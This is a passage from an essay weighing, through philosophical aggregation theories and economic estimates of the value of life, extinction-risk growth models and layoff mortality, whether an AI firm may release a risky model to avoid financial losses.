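An investor's $2,000 is 1,600 times as much, so the investor now has the larger complaint. The risk may not count at all by Voorhoeve's test. A 1 in 8 million chance of death is about the risk of a short drive, and someone who refused to make a short drive to spare a stranger a $2,000 loss would seem to care too little about strangers. If so, the 1,000 expected deaths don't count. Tomlin reports that the philosopher Michael Otsuka uses Kamm's principle to explain why many people's low risks of death shouldn't add up to outweigh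 one person's certainty of serious harm.

So under the same rule and numbers, the firm must wait or may release, depending on when we judge. Within this view, the choice of when to judge matters more than the size of the multiplier, because it determines whose losses count.

The main argument for judging before the event is that people have to act on the chances they know about. Thomson imagines a case in which kicking A would very probably save B's life, but B dies despite the kick. She thinks the kick was still permissible because it gave B an "advantage," which she measures by multiplying the increase in the probability of a good by how good it would be. If a chance of being saved can justify a kick even when nobody is saved, it seems natural to measure what the firm does to people by the chance of death it gives them.

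Another argument concerns speed limits. The philosopher Alastair Norcross says it seems plausible that we have no duty to impose a national speed limit of 50 miles per hour. Simons adds that most people accept this, although a lower limit would save lives and its main drawback would be longer journeys. Norcross concludes that convenience can outweigh deaths, and that enough headaches could too. Someone who judges the policy before anyone is harmed can agree that we have no such duty but deny that headaches can outweigh deaths, because each driver gets a real convenience in return for a tiny risk.

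Simons's example of a bus driver, Louise, also supports judging by individual risk. Her bus is full on Monday and carries one passenger on Tuesday. If only the total danger mattered, she could drive faster on Tuesday, but each passenger seems entitled to the same care. The legal philosopher John Oberdiek similarly thinks that the residents of a tower block and of a single house should be equally safe, and that the number of people at risk is irrelevant.

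This view becomes hard to believe when the numbers are as large as they are for the AI firm. A 1 in 8 million risk gives each person the same small complaint whether the firm imposes it on eight people or on 8 billion, but the expected number of deaths is one millionth in the first case and 1,000 in the second.

The result also depends on how much the firm knows about who is in danger. Suppose its engineers discover that the disaster could happen only in one city of a million people. Each resident now runs a 1 in 1,000 risk, worth $10,000 at the same price, which is five times an investor's loss. If 5 million people shared the danger, each person's complaint would equal an investor's. The same number of people would die in each case, but the firm would be in a better moral position if it hadn't found out where the disaster could happen. That is a strange implication for a moral view, and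 a company could exploit it by not investigating.

The argument from roads is also weaker for the AI firm than for drivers. Most people who run the risk of fast traffic also travel by road. Simons notes that some don't, and rewrites Norcross's example to cover fast roads through residential areas, where many of the victims get no real benefit. In the invented example, only one person in 80 is an investor or saver who would lose by waiting. The other 79 run the risk and get nothing from the firm's profits.

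Judging losses after the event avoids these results. If a million people are going to die, each of them loses her life, even if nobody could have identified her beforehand. But this approach has trouble with ordinary activities. Among a hundred million short drives to the pharmacy to get something for a headache, a few will probably kill someone. If we compare each headache separately with those deaths, no number of headaches relieved can justify the drives.

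The view must also account for the fact that the disaster probably won't happen. We could multiply the death by its 1 in 1,000 chance before testing for relevance. The death then counts as $10,000, and an investor's $2,000 is a fifth of that, which may well be relevant. Or we could test for relevance first, against a whole death, and apply the probability only when adding up the losses. The $2,000 is then excluded, as it was above. But it would also be excluded if the chance of a single death were one in a billion, so this version needs a cut-off for tiny risks, which brings the difficulties that Smith and Huemer raised for ranking lives above money.

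Both approaches have problems, but the case for judging before the event is strongest where the same people bear the risk and get the benefit, and where the number of people at risk is small or fixed. The release of the AI model meets neither condition, so limited aggregation helps the firm less than one might infer from the $1.25.

### Choices that change with the options

Several philosophers, including Norcross and Derek Parfit, argue that the rule leads to inconsistent choices. Suppose that a severed finger is relevant to paraplegia but not to death, that a thousand paraplegias outweigh one death, and that a billion severed fingers outweigh a thousand paraplegias. If a rescuer can prevent either the paraplegias or the severed fingers, she should save the fingers. If she has a third option, to save one person from dying, the fingers become irrelevant and she should prevent the paraplegias.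 The third option changes what she should do, although she shouldn't take it. She would therefore have a reason to find out whether the dying person can be saved, knowing that she won't save him.

Voorhoeve replies that ordinary morality works like this too. Suppose you have a spare room and could take in an asylum seeker for several months. That would be generous, but you aren't obliged to, and you would rather live alone. Then a friend asks to stay, and you once promised to return the favour of a long visit. You can't break the promise just to keep your privacy, but you can break it to do something as important as housing the asylum seeker. Your friend's request means you should now take in the asylum seeker, even though your friend doesn't get the room. Similarly, Voorhoeve thinks it would be disrespectful to someone to let him die to save other people's fingers, but not to prevent paraplegias.

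That is a good reply to the case of the fingers, and Tomlin finds it convincing. His own objections concern cases where each side has both large and small losses. He assumes that ten severe impairments outweigh one death, that ten mild impairments outweigh one severe one, and that a mild impairment is relevant to a severe one but not to a death.

Suppose we can save either Group A, which contains one dying person, or Group B, which contains ten people facing severe impairment. Under Voorhoeve's rule, we should save B. Now add one person facing mild impairment to A and a billion such people to B. The rule seems to require comparing each loss with the gravest loss in the other group. If so, the person added to A counts, because the gravest loss in B is severe impairment, but the billion added to B don't, because the gravest loss in A is death. If the original choice was close, we should now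 save A, even though everyone we added faces the same kind of loss and nearly all of them are in B.

We could instead compare every loss with the gravest loss on either side. Tomlin imagines a lifeboat crew heading for 100 people facing mild impairment rather than ten facing severe impairment elsewhere. The crew then learns that one of the 100 is also dying. The mild impairments are irrelevant next to his death, and ten severe impairments outweigh one death, so the crew has to turn around, even though it would have saved him if it had not known he was dying.

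The first problem can arise for the AI firm. Suppose that losing a job is relevant to a death, that a $2,000 loss is relevant to losing a job but not to a death, and that the disaster would also cost some homeowners $2,000 each in repairs. If we compare each loss with the losses on the other side, the homeowners' $2,000 counts because it is compared with lost jobs, while the investors' $2,000 doesn't because it is compared with deaths. The rule therefore treats equal losses unequally, and nothing in the idea of relevance explains why, even if some people will like the result.

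Defenders of the view have replied in several ways. Mann defends the rule against Tomlin in *The relevance view*. According to Liao and Lim, he argues that principles of this sort don't apply to the cases in question. Victor Tadros, a legal philosopher, proposes comparing losses in stages. We ask whether enough relevant losses on the other side match the gravest one, then move on to the next gravest, so a loss that is irrelevant at one stage may still count at another. Tomlin worries that one headache could then decide who lives, which Kamm wanted to avoid. Liao and Lim report that Joe Horton has found further difficulties in the proposal. Hart argues in *Tie-breaks and Two Types of Relevance* that neither this version nor one that settles relevance once for the whole decision can handle cases like Collin's sore throat without giving up plausible judgments elsewhere.

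Parfit has a different objection, which *Parfit on aggregation and iteration* (2012) endorses. He argues that ignoring small benefits can leave everyone worse off. Take a community of about a million people. For each member in turn, we can either give that member one more year of life or give everybody else one more minute. If we ignore the minutes because each is trivial beside a year, we choose the year every time, and everyone gains one year. If we had chosen the minutes every time, everyone would have gained about a million minutes, which is nearly two years.

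Tomlin suggests in reply that we should apply the rule to a whole series of decisions at once. If fifty AI firms each delayed a model, and each delay cost the same savers $2,000, each saver would lose $100,000. That loss might be relevant to a death even though $2,000 was not. The expected deaths would also be fifty times higher, but the financial losses would now count. A firm that judged only its own delay would miss this, and so would a regulator that looked at one firm at a time.

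### A fixed cut-off for serious losses

Liao and Lim avoid Tomlin's problems by deciding whether a loss is serious without comparing it with anything. They count a loss as serious if it deprives someone of food, water, the ability to think and move, the ability to form relationships, or anything else people need to pursue the basic activities of a good life. Losing a leg is therefore serious, but having liver spots is not. On their view, we add up the serious losses and ignore the others whenever a serious loss is at stake.

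Adding small losses to either group then never changes the result, because their relevance doesn't depend on which other losses are at stake. Tomlin's lifeboat crew also never has to turn around. If mild impairments fall below the line and severe ones above it, the crew heads from the start to the ten people facing severe impairment.

The fixed line also produces some odd results. If a 1-inch cut is just serious enough to affect how someone's body functions and a 0.9-inch cut is not, we must prevent one 1-inch cut rather than any number of 0.9-inch cuts, and enough 1-inch cuts would outweigh a death. Liao and Lim accept both results. They think the two cuts are less similar than they look, because only the 1-inch cut threatens a person's health.

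Liao and Lim also consider a case about money. Suppose we can either give a million people $1 million each, which they would spend on luxuries because they already have everything they need, or save one person from losing a limb. The fixed line implies that we should save the limb, even though the gifts add up to a trillion dollars. They are willing to accept this too, since nobody has a duty to pay for other people's luxuries.

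On this view, the average loss of $2,000 to the AI firm's savers matters less than how the losses affect particular savers. Most of them would still have everything on Liao and Lim's list. But suppose that one saver in a hundred would have to go without food or medical care. With a multiplier of 50, these million serious losses would justify the release if each were at least a twentieth as bad as a death. The $198 billion lost by the other 99 million savers would not count.

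## The view that every loss counts, at a price

An economist doing a cost-benefit analysis of the release would include that $198 billion. She would add up what everyone stood to lose by waiting, however little each person lost, and compare the total with the expected number of deaths multiplied by a price per death. On this view every loss counts, even one too small to change the answer.

The case for the view starts from what people can do with money. With another $2,000, a saver could mend a roof, visit a daughter abroad or retire a few weeks earlier. If it matters a little when one saver misses out on such things, it is hard to believe that it doesn't matter at all when 100 million do.

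People also trade safety for money all the time. According to the US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016), people consider the risk of injury and death when they choose jobs and products, and governments pursue the same safety benefits when they invest and regulate. In *Efficient Ethical Principles for Making Fatal Choices*, the legal scholar W. Kip Viscusi (2021) adds that resources are limited, so nobody can promise unlimited spending on safety. Suppose a government spends $50 million on guard rails that prevent one death, when the same money spent on ambulances would have prevented ten. Officials who apply one price per death to every project would fund the ambulances instead and save nine more people.

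A threshold deontologist can count money and still accept constraints. Under the sliding formula, a firm that endangers people without their consent must show a benefit m times as large as the harm. If she thinks it especially bad to endanger people for gain, she can choose a large m. If she also excludes money from B, she protects the victims twice. Even if she counts money, she can agree with Hurka that a country may not fight a war to end a mild recession, because the recovery would be worth far less than m times the deaths. She disagrees with him only about gains that are enormous compared with the deaths. But this argument assumes that money and lives belong on one scale, which a Kantian denies, and it needs an exchange rate between them.

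### How economists price a small risk of death

Economists derive the rate from small risks that people already run. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains the method with an example in which 100,000 people each say how much they would pay to cut their own chance of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. If everyone's risk fell by that much, we would expect one fewer death in the group. If the average answer is $100, the group would pay $10 million to prevent that death. This sum is the value of a statistical life.

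Wages provide another way to estimate it. Suppose roofers earn $1,000 a year more than similar workers on the ground, and run an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of dying at work. Then

value of a statistical life = extra pay ÷ extra risk = $1,000 ÷ (1/10,000) = $10 million

Among 10,000 roofers we would expect one extra death a year, and together they receive $10 million in extra pay for taking the risk. Real estimates are harder to make, because part of the extra pay may be for skill or unpleasant work.

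American agencies set their own figures. The US Department of Transportation uses $14.2 million for analyses with 2025 as their base year, up from $9.1 million for 2012, because prices and real incomes have risen. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) also relies on what people would pay for safety (*Standard RIA Values 2026*, 2026). Its estimates start from a review of research that found values from $4.2 million to $13.7 million in 2013 dollars (*Standard RIA Values 2025*, 2025), so even careful estimates can differ by a factor of three.

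A Kantian wants deaths to have no price because they matter more than money, but officials can also leave out the price and then ignore the deaths. The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Issues Jaw-Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life* (2026) reported that the EPA had for decades used a value of about $11.7 million per life to show that the benefits of cleaner air far outweigh the costs to business. In early 2026 the agency stopped doing this for fine particles and ozone, and considered only what the standards cost companies. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* rejects the agency's reasons as unsupported.

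### What the price does not cover

The EPA warns that the value of a statistical life doesn't estimate what anyone would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular person. A roofer who accepts $1,000 for a 1 in 10,000 chance of death would not accept $10 million to be killed, because she would not be alive to spend it. She would probably also refuse $5 million for a 50% chance of dying. The figure applies only to small risks, but the risk that the AI firm's release imposes on each person is small, 1 in 8 million if the danger falls evenly on everyone.

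A more serious problem is that the roofer agreed to her risk and was paid for it, whereas the firm in the example pays nobody. At $10 million per expected death, each person's risk from the release is worth $1.25. If the firm paid that sum to all 8 billion people, and all of them thought it fair, it would spend $10 billion and its investors would still be $190 billion better off than if it had waited. Everyone would gain in their own judgment, and the firm would arguably break no constraint. Economists often think it enough that the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do.

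Wages are evidence of the terms on which workers would accept a danger, but not that people have accepted a danger nobody asked them about. A threshold deontologist who uses the price therefore has a reason to keep her multiplier as well, because the price represents what people's safety is worth to them but leaves out the wrong of endangering them without asking, which the multiplier represents.

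The price also depends on income, because poor people can spend less on safety. If we priced each death by what the victim would have paid, the release would look better the poorer its victims were. Viscusi notes that government policies generally use average values for broad groups, which avoids this problem within a country. Using $10 million for everyone in the world extends this practice, but the justification is equal treatment, since many people in poor countries could never pay at that rate.

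The price of a statistical life doesn't settle Keating's World Cup case either. If each of the billion viewers would pay a dollar to avoid the interruption, their losses come to $1 billion, the price of 100 statistical lives. But the trapped technician is a known person who will certainly die, so that price doesn't apply to him. Anyone who thinks large enough monetary losses can outweigh his life needs a different argument.

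### Small steps from a death to a sum of money

Norcross, who also argued from speed limits that convenience can outweigh deaths, offers an argument built on a series of comparisons. If enough people suffer a harm slightly less bad than death, such as complete paralysis, the result seems worse than one death. If enough people suffer a harm slightly less bad than paralysis, that is worse than the paralysis of everyone in the first group. The comparisons continue through lost limbs and broken bones to mild headaches. If "worse than" carries over from one comparison to the next, some number of mild headaches is worse than a death.

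The argument extends to money in one more step. Most people would put up with a mild headache to avoid losing $2,000, so the loss is worse than the headache. If enough headaches are worse than a death, then enough losses of $2,000 are too.

If this argument works, it shows that some sum of money outweighs a life, but not which sum. Suppose there are eight steps from a death to a loss of $2,000. If it takes three lesser harms to outweigh one greater harm at each step, a death equals 3⁸ = 6,561 such losses, or about $13 million, which is close to the official price. If it takes ten, a death equals 100 million such losses, or $200 billion, and the AI firm's entire financial loss would balance a single death.

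Opponents reject different steps of the argument. Someone who ranks lives above money can accept every step from one bodily harm to another but reject the step from bodily harm to money. This position is awkward because a tiny risk of death is a kind of harm, and people accept such risks for money every day. Its defenders must say either that these people are mistaken or that we can't infer from the risks people take themselves how to weigh deaths they inflict on others. The second reply is better, because someone who risks only her own life has no victim to whom she must justify the risk.

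Liao and Lim draw a fixed line between serious losses and the rest, and they reject the step that crosses it. Voorhoeve can accept each step when only two neighbouring kinds of harm are at stake, but denies that the steps together justify comparing headaches with a death.

Norcross can object that how bad an outcome is shouldn't depend on what we compare it with. A defender of Voorhoeve's rule can reply that the rule concerns whom we ought to help, and that we might owe help to one dying man even if a billion headaches would be a worse outcome than his death. Any threshold deontologist already distinguishes what we ought to do from which outcome is better, because she thinks it can be wrong to bring about the better outcome. Norcross's conclusion therefore gives her some reason to count money toward B, but no reason to lower m.

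### The sum for the AI firm

At $10 million per life, the $200 billion is worth

$200,000,000,000 ÷ $10,000,000 = 20,000 lives

which is 20 times the 1,000 expected deaths. The release passes if m is 10, since it then needs to be worth 10,000 lives. It fails if m is 100, and it also fails at Cook's figure of 50.

If a life is valued at the Department of Transportation's $14.2 million, the same money is worth about 14,100 lives. The release is still permitted with a multiplier of 10 and forbidden with 100, but a multiplier of 15 would permit it at one value of a life and forbid it at the other. Disagreement about the multiplier matters more, since the suggested figures range from about 2 to 1,000. Whether the firm may release depends on which figure is used, and nobody has a good argument for one over the rest.

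The lost jobs hardly affect the result. If each of the 20,000 workers lost $100,000 before finding other work, the total would be $2 billion, or 200 lives at the same value per life. Limited aggregation gives a lost job far more weight than a saver's $2,000, but a simple cost-benefit analysis counts a dollar the same whoever loses it. Some workers may, however, also fall ill or die early because they lost their income.

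A view that counts every loss must also count every gain. If the firm's customers go to a rival while it waits, the rival's shareholders gain some of what the firm's investors lose, and only the difference is a loss to the world. The firm's forecast of lost profits can therefore be much larger than the amount that belongs in B. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find a related gap between a firm's incentives and the value of winning. In their model, once the market is large enough, firms race to build human-level AI even though achieving it has negative expected value.

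Pricing deaths can also require much more caution than firms show. If the disaster had a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people, the expected deaths would be 80 million. At $10 million each, they would cost $800 trillion, or 4,000 times the firm's loss. The release would fail even with a multiplier of 1. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) uses the same price for Americans in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each of them, more than a year's output per person. In his main scenario, where spending can remove half of a 1% extinction risk, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of national output on reducing it for ten years, even if nobody cares about future generations.

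### Economic growth against extinction

The firm's profits are a small part of what a society might give up by slowing AI down. Several economists have asked how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for much faster growth.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10% for every year people use it, with a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Let g be the growth rate, δ the yearly chance of extinction and v the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is worth running the AI for longer as long as

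g > δ × v

Jones estimates v from the value of a statistical life. If a 40-year-old's remaining 40 years are worth $10 million, each year is worth $250,000. That is about six times the $40,000 an average American consumes in a year, so v starts at 6. The 10% gain exceeds the loss of 1% × 6, or 6%, so people should use the AI. As they grow richer, v rises, and they should stop when it reaches 10.

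How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. Economists measure this by the coefficient of risk aversion, γ. When someone's consumption doubles, an extra dollar is worth half as much to her if γ is 1, and a quarter as much if γ is 2. With γ at 1, v reaches 10 only after 40 years, when people are 55 times as rich and have run a 1 in 3 risk of extinction. With γ at 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should never start, even with γ at 1.

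The difference is so large because above a γ of 1 there is a limit to how good extra consumption can make a life. With γ at 2, Jones's formula for the value of a year at consumption c is

u(c) = 7 − 1/c

where today's consumption is 1 and being dead is worth 0. A year at today's standard of living is worth 6, and a year of infinite wealth is worth 7. Gambling the 6 to gain 1 more makes sense only if the chance of losing is below 1 in 7, or about 14%. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would also bring people closer to 7. On Jones's assumptions about how much the future counts, this halves the advantage of instant infinite wealth, so the largest risk worth taking for it is about 7%.

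Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask a similar question about an AI that takes over the world's main decisions. If its goals match human welfare, consumption grows by 30% a year in their main case. If they don't, everyone dies at once. Without the takeover, consumption keeps growing by 1.75% a year. With γ at 1.5, an imaginary planner who discounts future welfare by 3% a year should accept the takeover only if the chance of extinction is below 0.28%. If extinction were certain but delayed, she should accept only if people would survive for at least 196 years.

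The table compares the largest one-off extinction risk worth taking under each set of assumptions.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Jones, 10% growth | Jones, infinite wealth at once | Jones, 10% growth and lifespans doubled | Growiec and Prettner, 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 45% |
| 1.5 | – | – | – | 0.28% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | – |

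In both models the tolerable risk falls sharply once γ exceeds 1, but at γ = 2 the two limits differ by a factor of several thousand. The reason is the value Growiec and Prettner give to being alive. Their model's faster growth can't explain the gap, because it should make the gamble more attractive. They measure consumption as a multiple of the minimum for survival, and their results fit a starting level of about 47,000 times that minimum. With γ at 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. Using Jones's figure in their calculation, with their growth and discount rates unchanged, raises the limit from 0.28% to about 16%.

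A planner who trusts the official price of a life should therefore prefer Jones's figures to the 0.28%. But wage studies cover risks to one person at a time. Jones admits that his planner treats a 10% chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of a tenth of the population, and that many people think these should not count equally. Someone who thinks extinction is much worse than the sum of the deaths has a reason to use a higher price, though she can't learn from wage studies how much higher.

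Neither calculation includes a constraint, because both planners choose the better gamble. A threshold would lower the limits on acceptable risk further. In Jones's model with 10% growth and γ at 2, the gain from AI is worth about 5% of the future that people would have without it. With a multiplier of 50, the largest acceptable risk would be about a fiftieth of that, or 0.1%. The case for a multiplier is weaker here than for the firm, since the people at risk would share in the growth, but they would still not have agreed to the gamble.

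### Longer lives and slower development

Jones finds that longer lives would justify much larger risks. If AI also halved the yearly death rate and so doubled life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable extinction risk with γ at 2 would rise from 4.9% to 29%. In his model, extra years of life don't lose their value as extra consumption does. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, also weighs the health and lifespans of people now alive and concludes that even high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Even economists who weigh all gains and losses together can thus find that large gains in wealth justify only small risks to life, while longer lives justify large ones. This partly supports people who rank lives above money, but it gives them no reason to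 think that money counts for nothing.

These calculations also compare a risky future with a safe one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, object that halting technological development isn't safe if a dangerous technology already exists. Faster development could then lower the total risk by producing a remedy sooner or by making people rich enough to spend more on safety. A firm could use this argument without mentioning its profits, because the benefit would be a smaller chance of disaster.

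An economist can also report the safety gain and the commercial loss separately, without setting a price per life, as Gan (2026) does in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. In his model, an AI company first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development plan, late but with more computing power. In his main scenario, this cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years' service. The 75% is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than a measurement. If it were roughly right, almost any price per life would favour the delay. In the AI firm's case, the safety gain and the commercial loss are much closer, so someone has to choose a price.

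The lower value of a dollar to people who consume more also affects that choice. Suppose the people who would lose the $200 billion consume on average twice as much as the people whose spending on safety produced the $10 million price. With γ at 2, each dollar they lose matters only a quarter as much. The loss then counts as $50 billion, or 5,000 lives. That is five times the expected deaths, so the release fails even with a multiplier of 10.

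## The view that economic losses count through the deaths and hardship they cause

Two savers each lose $2,000. One puts off a holiday, and the other goes without an operation. An economist would count both losses, even if she gave more weight to the second because that saver is poorer. On the view in this section, the first loss doesn't count, and the second counts only because the saver goes without an operation. B includes only the death, illness or destitution that results from losing money.

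On this view, as on Hurka's, merely economic goods can't justify killing, but people whom a severe recession impoverishes or kills count fully. The view also fits the formula L ≥ m × D from the discussion of ranking lives above money, as long as L includes people who would die if they lost their income. A threshold deontologist with Kantian sympathies can accept it without putting a price on anyone, because both sides of the formula count people.

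On this view, financial losses matter according to what they do to people. Lost wages in a poor household matter most, because the household may then lose its home or health insurance. The lost savings of a retired person with little else matter next. Lower returns to a rich investor matter least, because she can still afford food and medical care. Evidence about these effects can therefore test the ranking.

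### How much lost income costs a life

In 1992, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration had proposed limits on air contaminants in construction and maritime work. The White House budget office suspended its review of the rule, arguing that the rule might cause more deaths than it prevented because people who bear the cost of a regulation have less to spend on their own health and safety. Congress called two of the budget office's analysts to testify, and government auditors objected that a correlation between income and mortality doesn't show that one causes the other.

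Broughel and Viscusi (2017), in *Death by Regulation*, estimate how much income people must lose before one more of them dies. Studies that compare the death rates of richer and poorer Americans put the figure between $8 million and $26 million. Broughel and Viscusi think this is too low, because illness also makes people poor. They start instead from the value of a statistical life, which they set at $9.4 million. If people balance risks sensibly, they buy health care until another $9.4 million would prevent only one more death among them. When their income falls, they take only part of the loss out of health spending, so

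income lost per death = value of a statistical life ÷ share of each lost dollar that comes out of health spending

They estimate that Americans spend between 10.9% and 17.8% of their income on health, and that health spending falls by about 0.7% when income falls by 1%. Between 7.6 and 12.5 cents of each lost dollar therefore come out of health spending, which implies one death for every $75 million to $123 million lost. They suggest $100 million as a rule of thumb. An update, *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures* (Broughel and Viscusi 2021), puts the middle of the range at $108.5 million for 2019.

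At $100 million per death, the AI firm's financial loss comes to

$200,000,000,000 ÷ $100,000,000 = 2,000 deaths

These 2,000 deaths are twice the 1,000 expected from release, so the release passes only if the multiplier is 2 or less. The figure is a tenth of the 20,000 lives in the cost-benefit calculation because only about a tenth of each lost dollar would have gone to health. Even at $8 million per death, the lowest American estimate, the loss comes to 25,000 deaths, half of what a multiplier of 50 requires.

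The 2,000 deaths are probably an overestimate, because the calculation treats investors' wealth as if it were household income. A family whose income falls has to cut something, while a shareholder may just leave less to her heirs. Broughel and Viscusi's own review includes several studies of people whose wealth changed by luck. One found that lottery winnings had no effect on deaths or health care use among Swedish adults, and another found that stock market gains and losses didn't predict significant changes in health over eight years. A different Swedish lottery study did find that winners were less likely to die. Broughel and Viscusi reply that most studies that find no effect cover a few years or only adults, while income may matter most in childhood. That is a fair point about poverty in general, but it gives little reason to think that losing $2,000 would shorten a 50-year-old saver's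 life.

The losses of poor savers could matter much more. One study in the review found that it takes about twice as much lost income to cause a death among the richest fifth of Americans as among the poorest fifth. The gap may be even wider. Several states saved lives at a cost of $327,000 to $867,000 per life by extending Medicaid to more poor people. If poor households' own health spending is equally effective, and they cut it by a tenth of whatever they lose, one person would die for every $3.3 million to $8.7 million lost. If $20 billion of the firm's $200 billion came from such households, between 2,300 and 6,100 people would die, more than the rule of thumb gives for the entire loss. The firm therefore can't work out how many deaths its delay would cause without knowing who its savers are.

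### Deaths after mass layoffs

The evidence that losing a job shortens lives is stronger. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, followed 21,573 men in Pennsylvania who had worked for the same main employer from 1974 to 1979. They counted 7,256 of these men as displaced because they left between 1980 and 1986 and their old firms had shrunk to at least 30% below their peak. Social Security records showed who had died by 2006.

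In the year after displacement, the men's death rate was 50% to 100% higher than it would otherwise have been, and twenty years later it was still 10% to 15% higher. If the increase lasted for life, a man who lost his job at 40 would lose between 1 and 1.5 years of life expectancy. Men displaced near retirement showed little effect.

To test whether deaths rose only because firms lay off their sickest workers first, Sullivan and von Wachter compared everyone at the shrinking firms, including those who kept their jobs, with similar men at stable firms. An employer's choice of whom to dismiss can't affect that comparison, and the results were of similar size. The laid-off men's long-run earnings fell by 15% to 20%, which might explain between half and three-quarters of the lasting rise in deaths, though they caution that something else, such as depression, could both lower earnings and raise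 mortality.

On average, displacement added about 1.2 deaths per 1,000 men per year. If the AI firm's 20,000 workers suffered the same increase, about 24 more of them would die each year, or 480 over 20 years. More recent studies imply fewer deaths. *In Sickness and in Health*, by Gathmann, Huttunen and colleagues, matched employment records to death records and found 1,100 additional deaths for every 100,000 displaced men, with 40% of these deaths among the men's spouses. It found no such effect when women lost their jobs. *Job loss, firm-level heterogeneity and mortality*, a Dutch study, found that firm closures made older male workers 0.60 percentage points more likely to die within five years.

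| Study | Who lost their jobs | Extra deaths per 20,000 workers |
|---|---|---|
| Sullivan and von Wachter | Long-serving men in Pennsylvania | 480 over 20 years |
| Gathmann and colleagues | Men, counting deaths of spouses | 220 |
| *Job loss, firm-level heterogeneity and mortality* | Older men in the Netherlands | 120 within five years |

If half of the AI firm's workers are women, the 220 falls to about 110. *Job Loss, Unemployment Insurance, and Health* (Amorim, Britto and colleagues, 2024) found the same difference in Brazil, where mass layoffs raised men's risk of death by 23% but left women's unchanged.

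Other evidence suggests that the harm lasts. According to ETLA's *The Long-term Effects of Finland's Recession of the 1990s on Mortality*, a brief from a Finnish research institute, displaced workers had a 10% to 20% higher risk of death, and the effect was still visible 30 years later. Public Health Watch's *A weekly roundup of public health news* describes an American study from April 2026 of more than 7,200 workers, in which those who had been laid off once had a 23% higher risk of dying before 65. This is weaker evidence than the Pennsylvania study if poor health made some of these workers more likely to lose their jobs.

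The Pennsylvania figure is probably too high for an AI firm. Many of the displaced men were steelworkers who lost their jobs in a deep recession, and the average man lost about $200,000 in lifetime earnings. Software engineers might soon find similar work. *Reconsidering the Cost of Job Loss* (Cederlöf 2025) found that Swedish workers lost earnings permanently after mass layoffs but recovered fully after smaller ones. But cutting 20,000 jobs at one firm would be a mass layoff, and some of the workers would be cleaners and technicians with fewer alternatives.

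These are early deaths among people who would have died later anyway, so it may be fairer to count years of life lost. At 1 to 1.5 years each, 20,000 workers would lose 20,000 to 30,000 years. If a victim of the disaster would lose 40 years on average, the workers' loss equals that of 500 to 750 victims. This is still an overestimate if some of the workers are close to retirement.

Even so, job losses matter far more per dollar than investment losses. The men in Pennsylvania lost about $200,000 each, which would be $4 billion for 20,000 workers. If 480 of them died, that would be one death for about every $8 million lost, compared with one for every $100 million under the rule of thumb. A layoff takes away health insurance and a settled life as well as income, so the workers' losses would take priority over the investors' even if both groups were equally rich.

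### When a recession saves lives

A fall in economic activity can also reduce deaths. *Lives versus Livelihoods*, by Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues, compares parts of the United States that the Great Recession of 2007 to 2009 hit harder with parts that it hit less. They estimate that a rise in unemployment as large as the country's cut the yearly death rate by 2.3%, and that the effect lasted at least ten years. In a country where 3 million people die each year, this would mean 69,000 fewer deaths a year. Most of the benefit went to people with no education beyond high school. The paper attributes the fall in deaths mainly to side effects of reduced activity, including cleaner air.

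These results are consistent with the studies of layoffs. In a recession, some people lose their jobs, while everybody breathes cleaner air. The Finnish study *Are some populations resilient to recessions?* notes evidence that downturns raise mortality among the unemployed and lower it among those who keep their jobs. Someone who counts economic losses only through their effects on people has to count both groups. Lost output might even be a reason to wait, if the firm's business would have caused enough pollution. This person would also have to subtract any jobs the new model would destroy elsewhere. If it put 20,000 people at other firms out of work, the resulting deaths could offset those the release prevented.

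Suppose we ignore these offsets and use the highest figures from the main estimates, 2,000 deaths from the financial losses and 480 from the lost jobs. Suppose also that one worker in ten becomes destitute and that each case is half as bad as a death, which adds the equivalent of 1,000 deaths. The total is 3,480, so the release passes with a multiplier of 3 and fails with a multiplier of 4. If instead the investors' losses cause almost no deaths and the layoffs cause about 200, B is about 1,200 including the destitute workers, and the release fails with a multiplier of 2. If we leave those workers out, B is smaller than H, so waiting would be better even for someone who recognised no constraint.

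The firm could also protect its workers without endangering anyone by paying each of them $200,000. This would cost $4 billion, 2% of what it stands to lose by waiting. Money wouldn't replace everything a job provides, but the largest part of the harm in Pennsylvania seems to have been associated with lost earnings. There is also evidence that unemployment insurance reduces the rise in suicides after layoffs. Reaching a threshold is a reason to break a constraint only when there is no less harmful way to prevent the loss.

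### Lives the money could have saved

A firm might argue that many more lives are at stake in its losses, because the lost money could have saved people. An argument about proportionality in war gives this claim some support. Imagine a country that has just lost its harvest when a neighbour seizes a worthless strip of its land. It could retake the land in a long war that would kill 1,000 of its citizens, which would be disproportionate. It could instead buy modern weapons and win quickly, but then it couldn't afford to import food, and a million people would starve. If the first war is disproportionate, so is the second. The harms of a war must therefore sometimes include the deaths that the money spent on it would have prevented.

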